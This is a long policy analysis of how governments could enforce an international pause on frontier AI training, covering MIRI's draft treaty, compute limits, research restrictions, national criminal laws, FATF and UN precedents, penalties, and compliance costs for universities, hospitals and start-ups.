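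The MIRI draft would restrict research on cheaper or distributed training methods, research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable, and work on better AI chips and ways of making them. Officials would classify each restricted subject as either controlled, so researchers could continue under monitoring, or prohibited. Countries could not permit anyone to fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general capabilities.

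#### Checking compliance

An agency in each country would stay in contact with researchers in related fields and give them a secure way to report accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects, keep track of where they worked, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. The list of approved techniques for monitored runs would also help detect illegal research, because an unfamiliar method could be evidence of it.

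Interviewing researchers is feasible at the leading companies, which Scher and colleagues estimate have about 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps a few hundred people critical to frontier work. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge. No agency could interview all of them. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers could work on an entirely different approach to AI without attracting attention. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate.

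Publications are easier to police than private work because anyone can see them. Journals, conferences, universities and code-hosting sites could refuse papers and software on prohibited subjects. An anonymous author could still post a method elsewhere, and a method may fit on a few pages, which makes it easier to share than a model that takes up a terabyte. The rule would mainly bind people who want credit for their work, but they write most of the useful papers.

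#### Scientific freedom and the erosion of compute limits

The main objection is that governments would decide what scientists may study and say. The boundary is vague, because a cheaper way to train a model for cancer research may also work for a general one. Researchers unsure of the boundary may avoid legal work as well, including the safety research that a pause is meant to allow time for. Outsiders would also find it harder to check official claims about which methods were dangerous.

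Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They cite American precedents, including a 1946 law that makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. Whether that law is constitutional remains unsettled. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. Until 1996, the United States also treated encryption methods as military goods under its export rules. These cases show that governments have restricted research before, but not that similar restrictions would work for AI. A nuclear design is useless without material that is hard to get, while many AI researchers already have a computer that can test a new method.

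A better precedent may be the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on guidelines that ruled out some dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. They accepted limits because they had helped to write them. AI researchers might do the same if the list of prohibited subjects were short, but volunteers who publish models on principle would be harder to persuade.

The argument for restrictions is that without them, limits on computing become less effective as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design alone reduced the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. If someone published another advance of that size, 16 H100s could do the work of 115, and the time they need to reach the equivalent of the strict threshold would fall from five years to about eight months. Inspectors can't confiscate a published method, and it helps every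 covert group at once, while a delivery of 100 smuggled chips helps only one.

For a pause of a few months, this danger is probably too small to justify restricting what scientists publish. For a pause of several years, some restriction seems unavoidable, since the limits on chips would otherwise have to keep falling until they covered home computers. Governments could begin by restricting publication and funding, as Scher and colleagues suggest, and cover only general training methods that save a lot of computation and software for training across hidden sites. They could exempt teaching, theory and safety testing, and give researchers a quick decision and a right of appeal. A covert group could still run its own experiments, but it would no longer have access to the results of the world's best laboratories.

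## Making states enforce the rules on private groups

Governments would set the limits on chips, rentals and research in a treaty, which binds only the states that join it. A start-up or a sect that ignores the treaty commits no crime until its own country passes a law against doing so. Japan had no law against making sarin until April 1995, the month after Aum Shinrikyo released it in the Tokyo subway. In some countries a treaty becomes part of national law automatically, but prosecutors there still need a statute that defines the crime and sets the penalty.

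International courts can try individuals directly for a few crimes, such as genocide. Notes to the earlier treaty draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website suggest that governments might extend the concept of crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. But neither the United States nor China belongs to the International Criminal Court, so national police and courts would have to handle nearly all enforcement.

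The draft treaty requires each state to "prohibit and prevent" forbidden development on its territory. Passing a law only prohibits it, so a state that passed one but whose police never looked for hidden clusters would still be breaking the treaty.

### The laws each state would need

| Law | Main content | Difficulty with small actors |
|---|---|---|
| Offenses | Training above the limits, keeping an unregistered covered cluster, splitting runs or purchases, knowingly helping | Proving what a chip computed months ago |
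| Licensing | An authority that registers clusters and approves transfers and monitored runs | Applicants who lie about their purpose |
| Search powers | Routine inspection of registered sites, warrants for homes and other premises | Getting a warrant before the evidence disappears |
| Duties on sellers and providers | Identity checks, records, reports of suspicious orders | Small firms with nobody to do the checking |
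| Cooperation across borders | Extradition, shared evidence, rapid freezing of accounts and data | Members, money and chips in different countries |

The offense of keeping an unregistered cluster would probably be the most useful against covert actors, because police only need to find the chips and add up their capacity to prove it. Convicting a group of illegal training requires prosecutors to reconstruct months of computation, and the group may have erased the records.

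Legislators would have to define the offenses more narrowly than the draft treaty does. It presumes that anyone who trains above its limits without authorization is trying to create superintelligence. Governments might accept that presumption between themselves, but a criminal court that adopted it would treat a student who miscounted FLOP like a terrorist. Similarly, American prosecutors used the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's doorknob and mailbox. The Supreme Court overturned her conviction in 2014.

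The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime is a useful model for cooperation across borders. Each member keeps a contact point open day and night, and can ask another member to preserve computer data before sending a formal request for evidence. Formal requests often take months, while a group with 325 rented H100s would pass the strict threshold in 90 days. A pause would need the same kind of emergency request for rented chips and saved parameters.

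These laws take time to enact. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 and passed the implementing law 18 months later. The MIRI draft gives states 120 days to find and register their clusters, so governments would need a model law ready before they signed.

### Resolution 1540 and the limits of reporting

In 2003, investigators stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. A Malaysian factory had made the parts for a smuggling network led by the Pakistani nuclear scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan, and Malaysia had no export law that fit the case. The next year, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all states "to adopt and enforce appropriate laws" to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors (quoted in WorldECR, *Resolution 1540 renewal ‘shows Security Council flexibility’*, 2022).

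The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind every member state, including those that would never have signed a treaty. This power would be very useful for a pause, because a covert group could otherwise operate from a country that hadn't joined. But a resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto, so Russia, Britain and France would have to accept it as well as the United States and China.

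The 1540 Committee monitors compliance with Resolution 1540. Its experts record each state's laws in a standard table, relying largely on what the state reports. They don't grade the states, so there is no official compliance rate. By October 2025, 185 of the 193 UN members (96%) had reported at least once, and 39 (20%) had submitted a voluntary plan for carrying out the resolution (1540 Committee, 2025). The *1540er* (2026), a newsletter from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), reports that 157 had named an official as a contact point.

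These figures show that states report to the committee, but not whether anyone checks a factory or a shipment. Eight states had never reported 21 years after the resolution, and Malaysia didn't pass a comprehensive export law until 2010. The committee has little capacity to press states. Its experts visited four in the year to October 2025, and a United Nations summary of an August 2025 Security Council meeting mentions unfilled posts in the expert group.

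The committee also matches states that need help with those that offer it. Forty-six states offer help, but the committee received only five requests in the year after October 2024. A resolution on chips could use the same arrangement, but it should ask states for facts that outsiders can check, such as how many chips they registered, how many inspections they made and how many chips they couldn't find.

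### What the Financial Action Task Force adds

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) grades countries on how well they stop banks and other private businesses from handling criminal money. About 205 jurisdictions have committed to its 40 recommendations, which are standards rather than treaty obligations. Evaluators from other countries rate each country's laws against the recommendations and separately rate how well it achieves 11 outcomes, such as supervising banks properly and prosecuting money launderers.

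The two sets of ratings are very different. The figures below come from FATF (2022), except for the last, which comes from FATF (2025).

| What evaluators rated | Countries with a good rating |
|---|---|
| Laws overall | 76% |
| Laws on who really owns a company | 52% |
| Results on company ownership | 9% |
| Results on supervising private businesses | 10% |
| Results on prevention by the businesses themselves | 3% |
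| Results on UN sanctions against financing weapons of mass destruction | 16% |

The first figure had been 36% in 2012, so pressure from other governments seems to get laws passed. It is much less clear whether the laws reduce crime. Prosecutions remain rare in most countries, and FATF complains that many governments take a "tick box" approach. Counting statutes would therefore greatly overstate the strength of a pause regime. The poor results on company ownership are especially worrying, because a covert group would use front companies to buy chips or open cloud accounts.

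The evaluations also show where enforcement would be weakest. Large international banks generally understand their risks, while small financial firms, lawyers and estate agents usually don't. Small chip resellers would probably understand theirs no better. Regulation of new kinds of business also lags. In April 2024, three-quarters of countries complied only partly or not at all with the rules on cryptocurrency and similar assets, according to WorldECR (2025).

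Countries with serious failings go on a public "grey list" while they carry out an agreed plan. The worst go on a "blacklist", which in October 2026 contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. ID-Pal (2026), a company that sells identity checks, counted 22 countries on the grey list in June, and four left it in October. The lists don't themselves oblige anyone to act. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains that American banks' duties come from American law and banks use the lists to judge risk. The pressure comes from foreign banks, which may examine a listed country's payments more closely, making them slower and more expensive.

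Côte d'Ivoire is one of the successes. After FATF put it on the grey list in October 2024, it tightened supervision of banks, improved access to ownership records and prosecuted more cases. FATF removed it two years later, after an on-site visit to check the reforms, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). Two years is quick for reforming a financial system, but a group with 325 H100s could complete eight runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. The evaluations are even slower. They began in 2013, and by the end of 2021 evaluators had finished only 120 of 205 jurisdictions. FATF also leaves its ratings of results unchanged until the next evaluation, as the London think tank RUSI points out.

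A chip regime could apply pressure faster than a bank boycott, which depends on thousands of separate decisions. Few firms make chips, so governments could tell Nvidia and AMD to stop supplying a country on the day they listed it. The MIRI draft already contains part of this idea, since it would allow transfers of chip-making machines only after an assessment of the risk that the receiving country would divert them or leave the treaty.

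Results would also be easier to measure for chips than for criminal money, whose total nobody knows. If inspectors chose 300 chips at random from a country's register and found every one, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% were missing. In a country with 100,000 registered chips, nearly 1,000 could still be missing, enough for about 60 groups to have 16 each. The test also wouldn't detect chips that were never registered.

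Some governments will fail to enforce the rules because they lack staff and money. According to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*, FATF's president reported in October 2026 that 84% of the outcomes its evaluators had rated in the least developed countries showed low effectiveness. Richer members would have to pay for inspectors and training, because cutting off chips would not help those governments find the chips already in their countries.

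### Which penalties work on whom

A fine deters a company only if the expected loss exceeds the gain. If the authorities catch one violator in five, a start-up that would gain $10 million from an illegal training run will be deterred only by a fine of more than $50 million. But a start-up with $5 million in the bank can lose only $5 million, so its expected loss is at most $1 million, however large the fine. Large developers can pay fines and have much more to lose, above all their permission to operate chips worth billions of dollars.

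The table gives rough judgments, since nobody has tested these penalties on illegal AI training.

| Measure | Works best on | Works worst on |
|---|---|---|
| Fines and loss of licenses | Large developers, universities, well-funded start-ups | Groups without assets or a license |
| Prison terms | Founders, academics, smugglers | Committed believers, people beyond extradition |
| Liability of suppliers | Resellers, cloud companies, landlords | Thieves and groups that already have chips |
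| Seizure of hardware | Any group that police can locate | Groups with copies of the model elsewhere |
| Rewards and immunity for informants | Employees and hired technicians | Small groups of close friends |

The threat of prison can deter the people behind a company that has no money to pay a fine. States still need to catch violators, though, because criminologists generally find that the likelihood of punishment deters more than its severity. American law already allows up to 20 years in prison for an export violation, yet the chip shipments alleged in the Los Angeles case continued for 33 months.

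Members of an ideological group may accept prison for something they consider vital. The best way to influence such a group is through its suppliers, who don't share its beliefs and can lose their businesses. In July 2025, Cadence, an American company that makes chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. A penalty of that size makes other firms check their customers. Suppliers should be liable for ignoring warning signs, but if they were liable every time a customer deceived them, they might refuse to serve small customers.

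Police can stop a training run by seizing the group's chips, whether or not the group fears punishment. If the group spent its savings on the chips, this may stop it permanently. Police need to seize the saved parameters at the same time. The law should also let owners challenge a seizure quickly, since police will sometimes take the wrong computers.

Informants are a bigger threat to large groups. If each member had a 5% chance of reporting the group in a given year, a group of five would have a 23% chance of exposure and a group of 50 would have a 92% chance. Prosecutors could raise those odds by promising immunity to the first member who confesses, as American antitrust authorities do with price-fixing cartels. The earlier MIRI draft would also protect suppliers and relatives who help an informant, cancel secrecy agreements that forbid reporting, and offer asylum, which matters most when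 the informant's government is protecting the project.

### Countries outside the agreement

A group can avoid enforcement at home by moving to a country that hasn't joined the pause. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues in an essay that a pause can survive this if the coalition includes the United States, China and the countries that control other essential parts of the chip industry, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. Outsiders then couldn't buy new chips or the machines to make them, and their existing chips would gradually wear out. They also couldn't rent many chips from abroad, because inspectors would monitor the coalition's clusters.

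The coalition would also forbid its citizens to fund, teach or work on banned research anywhere in the world, and might arrest those who did. It would offer former AI developers paid work on safer research. Countries that joined would get access to shared computing and help paying for enforcement. Those that refused would face import bans on their AI services.

This is persuasive for a country that wants to build frontier models, which takes hundreds of thousands of chips. A private group that wants to exceed the strict threshold needs only a few hundred chips, and many countries already have that many. The essay says that research outside the coalition could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in computing, but that this would probably take many years. It would take that long only if algorithmic progress slowed a great deal. At g = 10, work that now takes 325 chips would take about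 33 after one year and three after two.

A small country would gain very little by hosting a private group that violates the pause. Its government would risk losing its supply of chips to protect a few foreigners, so a private warning from the United States and China might be enough to make it act against the group. Governments that are already under heavy sanctions, or that want the group's model themselves, would be harder to persuade.

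Free Beacon argues from the history of nuclear weapons that treaties don't persuade such governments. In its view, most American allies gave up the idea of building a bomb because they trusted the United States to defend them. Israel built one when American support was uncertain, and the treaty didn't deter Pakistan or North Korea. Free Beacon also argues that Washington can't offer an equivalent guarantee for AI, because cyberattacks are constant and no government would expect others to punish an attacker on its behalf.

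The nuclear record is better than that suggests. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and only nine have them today. Guarantees and the treaty probably both helped. Still, the objection points to a weakness in MIRI's plan, because most of its inducements are economic. Scher and colleagues do mention offering security. A coalition could share its best defensive AI with members, which might reassure governments more than cheap computing would.

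But the nuclear treaty's record of a few failures in half a century is reassuring only if the world could survive a few failures of an AI pause. The notes to the earlier MIRI draft compare the creation of a single superintelligence outside the treaty to a mass thermonuclear exchange. If that comparison is right, a pause would have to do much better than the nuclear treaty did, or end before the first failure.

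### States that shelter a private project

A member state might also let a private group break the limit and deny knowing about it. Scher and colleagues name covert projects backed by member states as one of the two main threats to the agreement, the other being countries outside it. The Khan network shows how hard it is to establish who is responsible. Pakistan's government said Khan had acted without its approval, pardoned him in 2004 and never let foreign investigators question him directly.

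Under international law, a state is usually responsible for a private group's actions only if it directs or controls them. The International Court of Justice applied a strict version of this test in 1986, when it found that American money, weapons and training for the Nicaraguan contras didn't make the United States responsible for everything the contras did. The duty to prevent forbidden AI training avoids much of the difficulty of proving state control. Accusers would have to show that the project existed and that the government failed to stop it, but not that anyone in the government ordered it.

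Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, suggest exposing hidden projects by comparing chip makers' production and sales records with the computing power that each country declares. This should work for a project large enough to rival those at the frontier. But if a country with a million chips sheltered a group with 325, the discrepancy would be 0.03%, which could easily be a clerical error, so an informant would be a better source.

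A government could also leave the treaty openly. The earlier MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up its covered clusters and chip-making machines or let inspectors disable them. The nuclear treaty requires only three months' notice and doesn't require the state to surrender equipment. The stricter rule gives other governments time to react, but a state determined to leave would probably refuse to hand anything over.

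### From suspicion to response

The earlier MIRI draft sets out a procedure for disputes between states:

| Step | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Query | One state raises a concern and the other must explain | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to explain |
| Decision to inspect | The executive council votes, with a majority needed | None stated |
| Inspection | The host admits inspectors, while officials watch the site and may search vehicles leaving it | 24 hours |
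| Finding of a violation | The council may order extra monitoring or the surrender of chips, or call for sanctions | None stated |
| "Protective Actions" | States may sabotage, seize or destroy the hardware | Only as a last resort, except in emergencies |

Even if the council voted at once, inspectors might not arrive until the sixth day. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, before its government had to explain. The procedure is quick enough for a group with 325 chips, which would be about 7% of the way through its run by the sixth day.

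Most cases involving small actors should begin with ordinary police cooperation rather than this procedure. If the host government is cooperative, a foreign agency can call its counterpart, and local police can freeze the accounts, get a warrant and seize the machines. The draft also limits the procedure to 20 inspections a year in each country, too few for a distributed network with hundreds of sites. Governments should turn to the council when the local police refuse to act or are suspiciously slow.

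#### The dispute over force

MIRI defends allowing military action by arguing that superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone, so states could invoke their right of self-defense before anyone had built it. The draft requires any action to be necessary and proportionate, and forbids using it to take territory or change a government. The attacking state must publish its reasons and stop once the danger has passed. Supporters can add that sanctions alone didn't stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, and that a government is more likely to admit inspectors if it believes it could lose the data center by refusing.

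The legal basis for using force is weak. The UN Charter recognizes self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers extend this to an imminent attack, but training a model is neither. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. Members of a pause treaty could promise not to retaliate against one another, but they couldn't waive the rights of a country that had never joined. The Security Council could lawfully authorize force, unless a permanent member vetoed it to protect itself or an ally.

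Force also carries practical risks. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist, and a data center is easier to misjudge than a missile. States are unlikely to bomb a data center in a nuclear-armed country, so the threat would apply mostly to weaker states. Choussat and Khoja describe less violent options, such as export controls, corrupting a project's training data, or an attack like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges. Sabotage can also provoke retaliation, and Stuxnet did not stop Iran from later installing many more centrifuges.

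Bombing makes little sense against a small group, because its chips may be in an apartment building and a copy of its model may be in another country. The case for force is strongest for a large facility that a government is openly protecting, where police can't enter and sanctions have failed. But even in that case, the draft lets a state act on its own judgment of the evidence, and the council reviews the action only afterward. Requiring a refused inspection before any attack, except when a training run is about to finish, would give the accused government a last chance to show that the building contains something else.

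## Keeping the burden on lawful small developers bearable

Nearly everyone these laws would cover has nothing to hide. A limit low enough to apply to a covert group with a few dozen chips also applies to universities, hospitals and start-ups that own the same machines. If complying is too burdensome, they will oppose the pause, move to countries outside it or stop telling the authorities what they own.

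### Lawful clusters above the limit

The MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, leaves nearly all individuals unaffected, but institutions often own far more. The cluster sizes in the table come from announcements between 2023 and 2025, and some clusters have grown since.

| Owner | Chips | Times the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford University (Marlowe) | 248 H100s | 16 |
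| Princeton University | 300 H100s | 19 |
| Harvard's Kempner Institute | 384 H100s and 144 A100s | 27 |
| University of Texas at Austin | 600 H100s | 38 |
| Andromeda, which two investors built for start-ups they fund | 2,512 H100s | 157 |
| Imbue, a start-up | About 4,000 H100s | 250 |

Hospitals can do useful work with much less computing power. In 2023, researchers at NYU Langone Health in New York published a language model they had trained on patients' notes, using 24 A100s for three weeks. Those chips are about as fast as eight H100s, and the run took roughly 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, half the MIRI draft's threshold for monitoring. The hospital could have done this without registering anything. But 24 of the newer B200s equal about 55 H100s, so the draft's chip limit will cover more hospitals as they replace their old chips.

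The worldwide number of lawful clusters above the limit is uncertain. If a tenth of the 3.36 million chips that Epoch AI couldn't trace to large companies or China were in lawful clusters of 100, there would be more than 3,000 of them. That share is a guess, and the true number of clusters could easily be several times higher or lower. Either way, a regulator would have to deal with many more small owners than large developers.

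### How a pause favors incumbents

Some compliance costs are nearly the same for a small cluster as for a large one. Suppose a covered site needs one full-time employee, at $150,000 a year (an invented figure), to keep the register, prepare applications and receive inspectors. A lab with 64 H100s, worth $2 million at MIRI's price, would spend 7.5% of its hardware's value on that employee every year. A developer with 100,000 H100s could hire a hundred such employees for less than 0.5% of its hardware's value.

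The MIRI draft would add to the cost of each training run above 10²² FLOP. The lab would have to submit all its training code and data, along with an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors would then have to approve the run in writing at the site, and either side could refuse. A run just above the threshold costs as little as $14,000 in rented computing, so bringing in the inspectors might cost as much as the run.

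The second advantage is revenue, because large developers could go on selling the models they already have. A SemiAnalysis analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) expected no material slowdown in their growth. The newspaper put Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 at more than $11.5 billion. A pause would also spare such a company the expense of training a successor. By contrast, a start-up that has $50 million, spends $3 million a month and hasn't finished its first model would run out of money in 17 months.

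Smaller companies have made this complaint about the slowdown that the large ones proposed in September 2026. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, an Emirati-backed developer of open models, told NPR (*How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, 2026) that whoever has the strongest model when the slowdown starts would dominate the market. He puts his institute about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Alvaro Bedoya, a former US Federal Trade Commissioner, said that companies locked out this way can only sell themselves to an incumbent or close.

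Bellamy's institute has an interest in the outcome, but the reasoning is sound for a company that trains its own models. Companies that build products on other people's models would suffer less, and any of them could use the open models already released. Investors also didn't treat the slowdown as good for incumbents. Shares in SoftBank, which owns part of OpenAI, fell 11% on the first trading day after the proposal, although OpenAI had also said it wouldn't go public that year.

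Cohere, a Canadian start-up, objected specifically to a slowdown that companies coordinate privately. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on similar grounds, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow down. A pause imposed by law would largely avoid that complaint, since the companies would be obeying a statute, but it would not by itself help a start-up to compete.

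Some rules written for large developers wouldn't work for small ones. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the US government could require frontier companies to use a minimum share of their computing, such as 70%, to serve outside customers. At 100%, the rule becomes a pause, because chips that aren't serving customers must stand idle. A frontier company would still earn money under this rule, but a university lab would have to switch off its whole cluster because it has no customers. The proposal covers only frontier companies, and extending it to everyone would require a different rule for research groups.

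### A freeze or a common ceiling

A pause could freeze each developer at the level of its own best model, or let everyone train up to a common ceiling, such as the level of the leading model.

A freeze is the simpler rule to enforce, because any very large training run is a violation. It also adds no new frontier models for someone to steal or misuse. But it keeps developers in the order they held on the day it starts, and a newcomer with no model would have no existing level to be frozen at. A developer that had delayed a training run to do more safety work would permanently remain behind one that had hurried.

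Under a common ceiling, Bellamy's institute could close its six-month gap and customers would have more suppliers, but the risk would be greater. If each developer had a 2% chance a year of having its model stolen, the yearly chance of at least one theft would be about 6% with three developers at the ceiling and 18% with ten. Inspectors would have to allow some very large runs and stop others, without knowing in advance how capable each model would be. A laggard with better methods than the leader's could pass the ceiling by accident. Laggards would also keep the staff and machines needed to go further if the pause collapsed.

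The MIRI draft would largely freeze the gap between established companies and newcomers. Nobody may start a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, but companies may keep selling models they trained with much more. A newcomer could therefore use only a five-hundredth of the computation that went into Grok 4. If training methods became ten times more efficient each year, the newcomer could match that model after 2.7 years. If they became three times more efficient each year, it would take 5.7 years. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to prevent this progress, so the newcomer might never catch up lawfully.

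A better compromise would freeze large training runs and require the leaders to sell access to their models on equal terms. Cohere could then build products on a leading model and compete on price, service or special skills, while the parameters stayed on the leader's machines. A regulator would have to decide what counts as equal terms and stop the leader from charging ruinous prices. That is difficult, but telecommunications regulators have long experience making dominant companies open their networks to competitors.

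### Remedies and their costs

Simple licenses would help groups whose training is clearly narrow. Officials could use the exceptions in the MIRI draft to presume approval for runs between the monitored and strict thresholds, or to allow larger runs under supervision. A hospital might register its data and method once a year, then train as often as it liked while inspectors checked a sample of its runs.

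A developer could misuse a medical license to train a general model. Inspectors could often detect this by checking the training data, since a model for interpreting X-rays doesn't need large amounts of general web text. But developers often build medical assistants by adapting general language models, and these assistants would be hard to classify.

Reading the data also puts patients' privacy at risk. The draft requires access to be supervised and logged, and it forbids inspectors to remove data from the site. Foreign officials could still see medical records, and many hospitals would have to refuse them access. The national health regulator could instead examine the records and certify what the data set contains, but this would work only if the other countries trusted its certificate.

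**Shared clusters** would spread the fixed costs. If 20 labs used one monitored site, the $150,000 employee in the earlier example would cost each of them $7,500 a year. Some governments already provide shared machines, such as Britain's Isambard-AI in Bristol. Its 5,448 chips are each roughly as fast as an H100, so it has about as much computing power as 85 labs with 64 H100s each. AI Futures Project suggests making frontier companies devote perhaps 25% of their computing to safety research with published results, or donate it to outside safety nonprofits. A quarter of 100,000 H100s could supply about 390 labs of that size, though the government would have to widen the proposal before a hospital could benefit.

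Researchers would have to queue for shared machines, and a committee would decide who gets time on them. Researchers who now try an idea the same afternoon might have to apply weeks ahead. The arrangement may not need to be permanent. Scher and colleagues expect engineers would need two to five more years to develop chip monitoring that resists tampering, and perhaps one or two more to fit it to existing chips. Labs could then move their machines back to their own premises, though the machines would be old by then.

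The hardwired pause would affect laboratories more severely, because it would eventually retire nearly all chips that can train models. Mint suggests that countries could jointly run "scientific preserves", where researchers use training chips for declared, transparent work. This would suit a physics department that publishes its results anyway, but a start-up might have to show competitors the method it hopes to sell.

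**Compensation** would be fairest where an owner has to give up its chips. The US Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and Scher and colleagues mention this as a possible legal route. Courts are much less likely to order payment when an owner keeps the property and loses only one profitable use of it. A lab that moved its chips to a shared site might therefore get nothing unless the law specifically provided for compensation.

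The price should be based on what the chips were worth before the government announced the pause, since the announcement could sharply change their value. Paying 1,000 labs $31,000 for each of their 64 H100s would cost about $2 billion, or about $2 million per lab. Renting 64 H100s continuously costs $1.1 million to $1.7 million a year at $2 to $3 per chip per hour, so each lab's payment would cover only 14 to 21 months of renting replacements.

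Appeals matter most to researchers with short grants, for whom a slow approval can be as bad as a refusal. The authority should explain each refusal in writing, and an official who had no part in the decision should review it within a fixed time, perhaps two weeks. For work in an established low-risk category, an application could count as approved if the authority doesn't answer in time. If that rule covered all applications, a covert group could flood the office with them and wait for one to go unanswered.

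### Concentration of power

Some opponents of a pause think enforcement is more dangerous than the small developers it is meant to stop. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a pause would do more harm than good even if governments could impose it, because global enforcement would raise the risk of permanent tyranny too much.

The MIRI draft gives critics some reason to worry. Officials would track chips and researchers, and they might install remote switches that let the executive council disable chips when it can't verify compliance. An authority that disliked a university's politics could delay the university's applications and cite safety as the reason. Either country's inspectors can refuse a run, so China could block an American start-up in retaliation for a trade dispute, and the United States could do the same to a Chinese one.

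Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is a greater threat to freedom, because control of a superintelligence could end up with one to ten people. They suggest multilateral control, narrowly defined powers and transparency as safeguards. Their comparison persuades only people who think superintelligence may come soon. For anyone who doubts this, the alternative to the regime is ordinary competition among AI companies, and new surveillance powers look much harder to justify.

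The form of the rules also affects how easily officials can abuse them. AI Futures Project points out that a numerical limit on computing applies to all frontier companies equally, so a government can't readily use it to punish one it dislikes. Bribery is easier to expose too, because it is much easier to check whether a company exceeded the limit than to challenge an official's judgment that a model is safe.

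This complicates the remedies above, because each exception for medical or low-risk work helps small developers but also lets an official decide who gets it. Precise categories reduce this discretion. The authority could also publish how many applications it refuses and how long its decisions take, with separate figures for large companies, start-ups and universities, so that any bias toward incumbents would be visible. Legislators could make the powers expire every few years unless they vote to renew them, but a brief political quarrel could then end the pause.

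Companies could gain too much power as well. The duty to sell access on equal terms would need to start on the same day as the pause, to keep the leading companies from exploiting a protected market. A start-up with enough money for 17 months can't wait several years for an antitrust case.

### A test for the whole package

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, offer a useful test. Writing for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, in August 2026, they weighed a possible slowdown of automated AI research and set five criteria for any government action:

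- It targets only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- It costs little, or has clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely.
- It doesn't systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories and countries.
- It doesn't create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

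A pause does best on the second criterion, because people could keep using existing models. It would still slow some uses, since hospitals and companies often have to adapt a model to their own data. The remedies, especially annual licenses, would help with this.

The first and third criteria are much harder to meet. A limit of 10²² FLOP covers many runs that are almost certainly harmless, and the costs begin immediately even if the danger never appears. Some of what the money buys would have other uses, since a chip register would also help governments enforce export controls. But a strict pause would be expensive whatever exceptions it included.

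The fourth criterion favors a binding law over a voluntary pause, which only careful developers would observe. It also counts against a simple freeze, which rewards the developers who moved fastest before it. Equal access to the leading models would reduce that reward without allowing more large training runs. Meeting the fifth criterion depends mostly on the regime's appeals, published figures and rules on market power, so the first version of the law should include them.

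Fist and colleagues designed the criteria for preparing under uncertainty, and they aren't sure that slowing AI would be worth its disadvantages. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely within a few years could reasonably accept a regime that fails the third criterion. Failing the fourth or fifth is harder to excuse, because governments could avoid much of the resulting harm without weakening the limit.

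### A university group with 64 H100s

A university research group with eight servers of eight H100s each, worth about $2 million at MIRI's 2025 price, would have four times the limit in the MIRI draft, so its hardware would be a covered cluster. The group wouldn't have to register that hardware under the limits proposed by Aguirre or by Miotti and colleagues.

The group has 120 days to register all 64 chips and how it has connected them. After that, it must get approval before moving a chip and give the authorities at least 14 days' notice. It also needs permission to throw away a broken chip or sell its parts.

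The group would probably also have to move its servers to a shared facility and use them remotely. If the move took six weeks, the group would lose about 64,500 chip-hours, and renting replacements would cost $129,000 to $194,000.

**What it may train.** The table assumes that the whole cluster runs at 40% of its peak speed with 16-bit arithmetic.

| Work | Computation | Time | Rule in the MIRI draft |
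|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt an existing 70-billion-parameter model with 1 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 5 hours | No approval needed |
| Train a 3-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens | 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1.6 days | No approval needed |
| Train a 7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10²² FLOP | 19 days | Approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
| Post-train an existing model up to the legal maximum | 10²³ FLOP | 46 days | Approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
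| Train a new model up to the strict threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | 15 months | Approval and monitoring, with anything larger forbidden |

The strict threshold hardly limits the group, because few academic projects can occupy a whole cluster for 15 months. The group loses more by waiting for approval and giving up control of its own machine room. A doctoral student who needs five medium-sized runs and waits three weeks for each approval would lose 15 weeks, unless one license covered all five.

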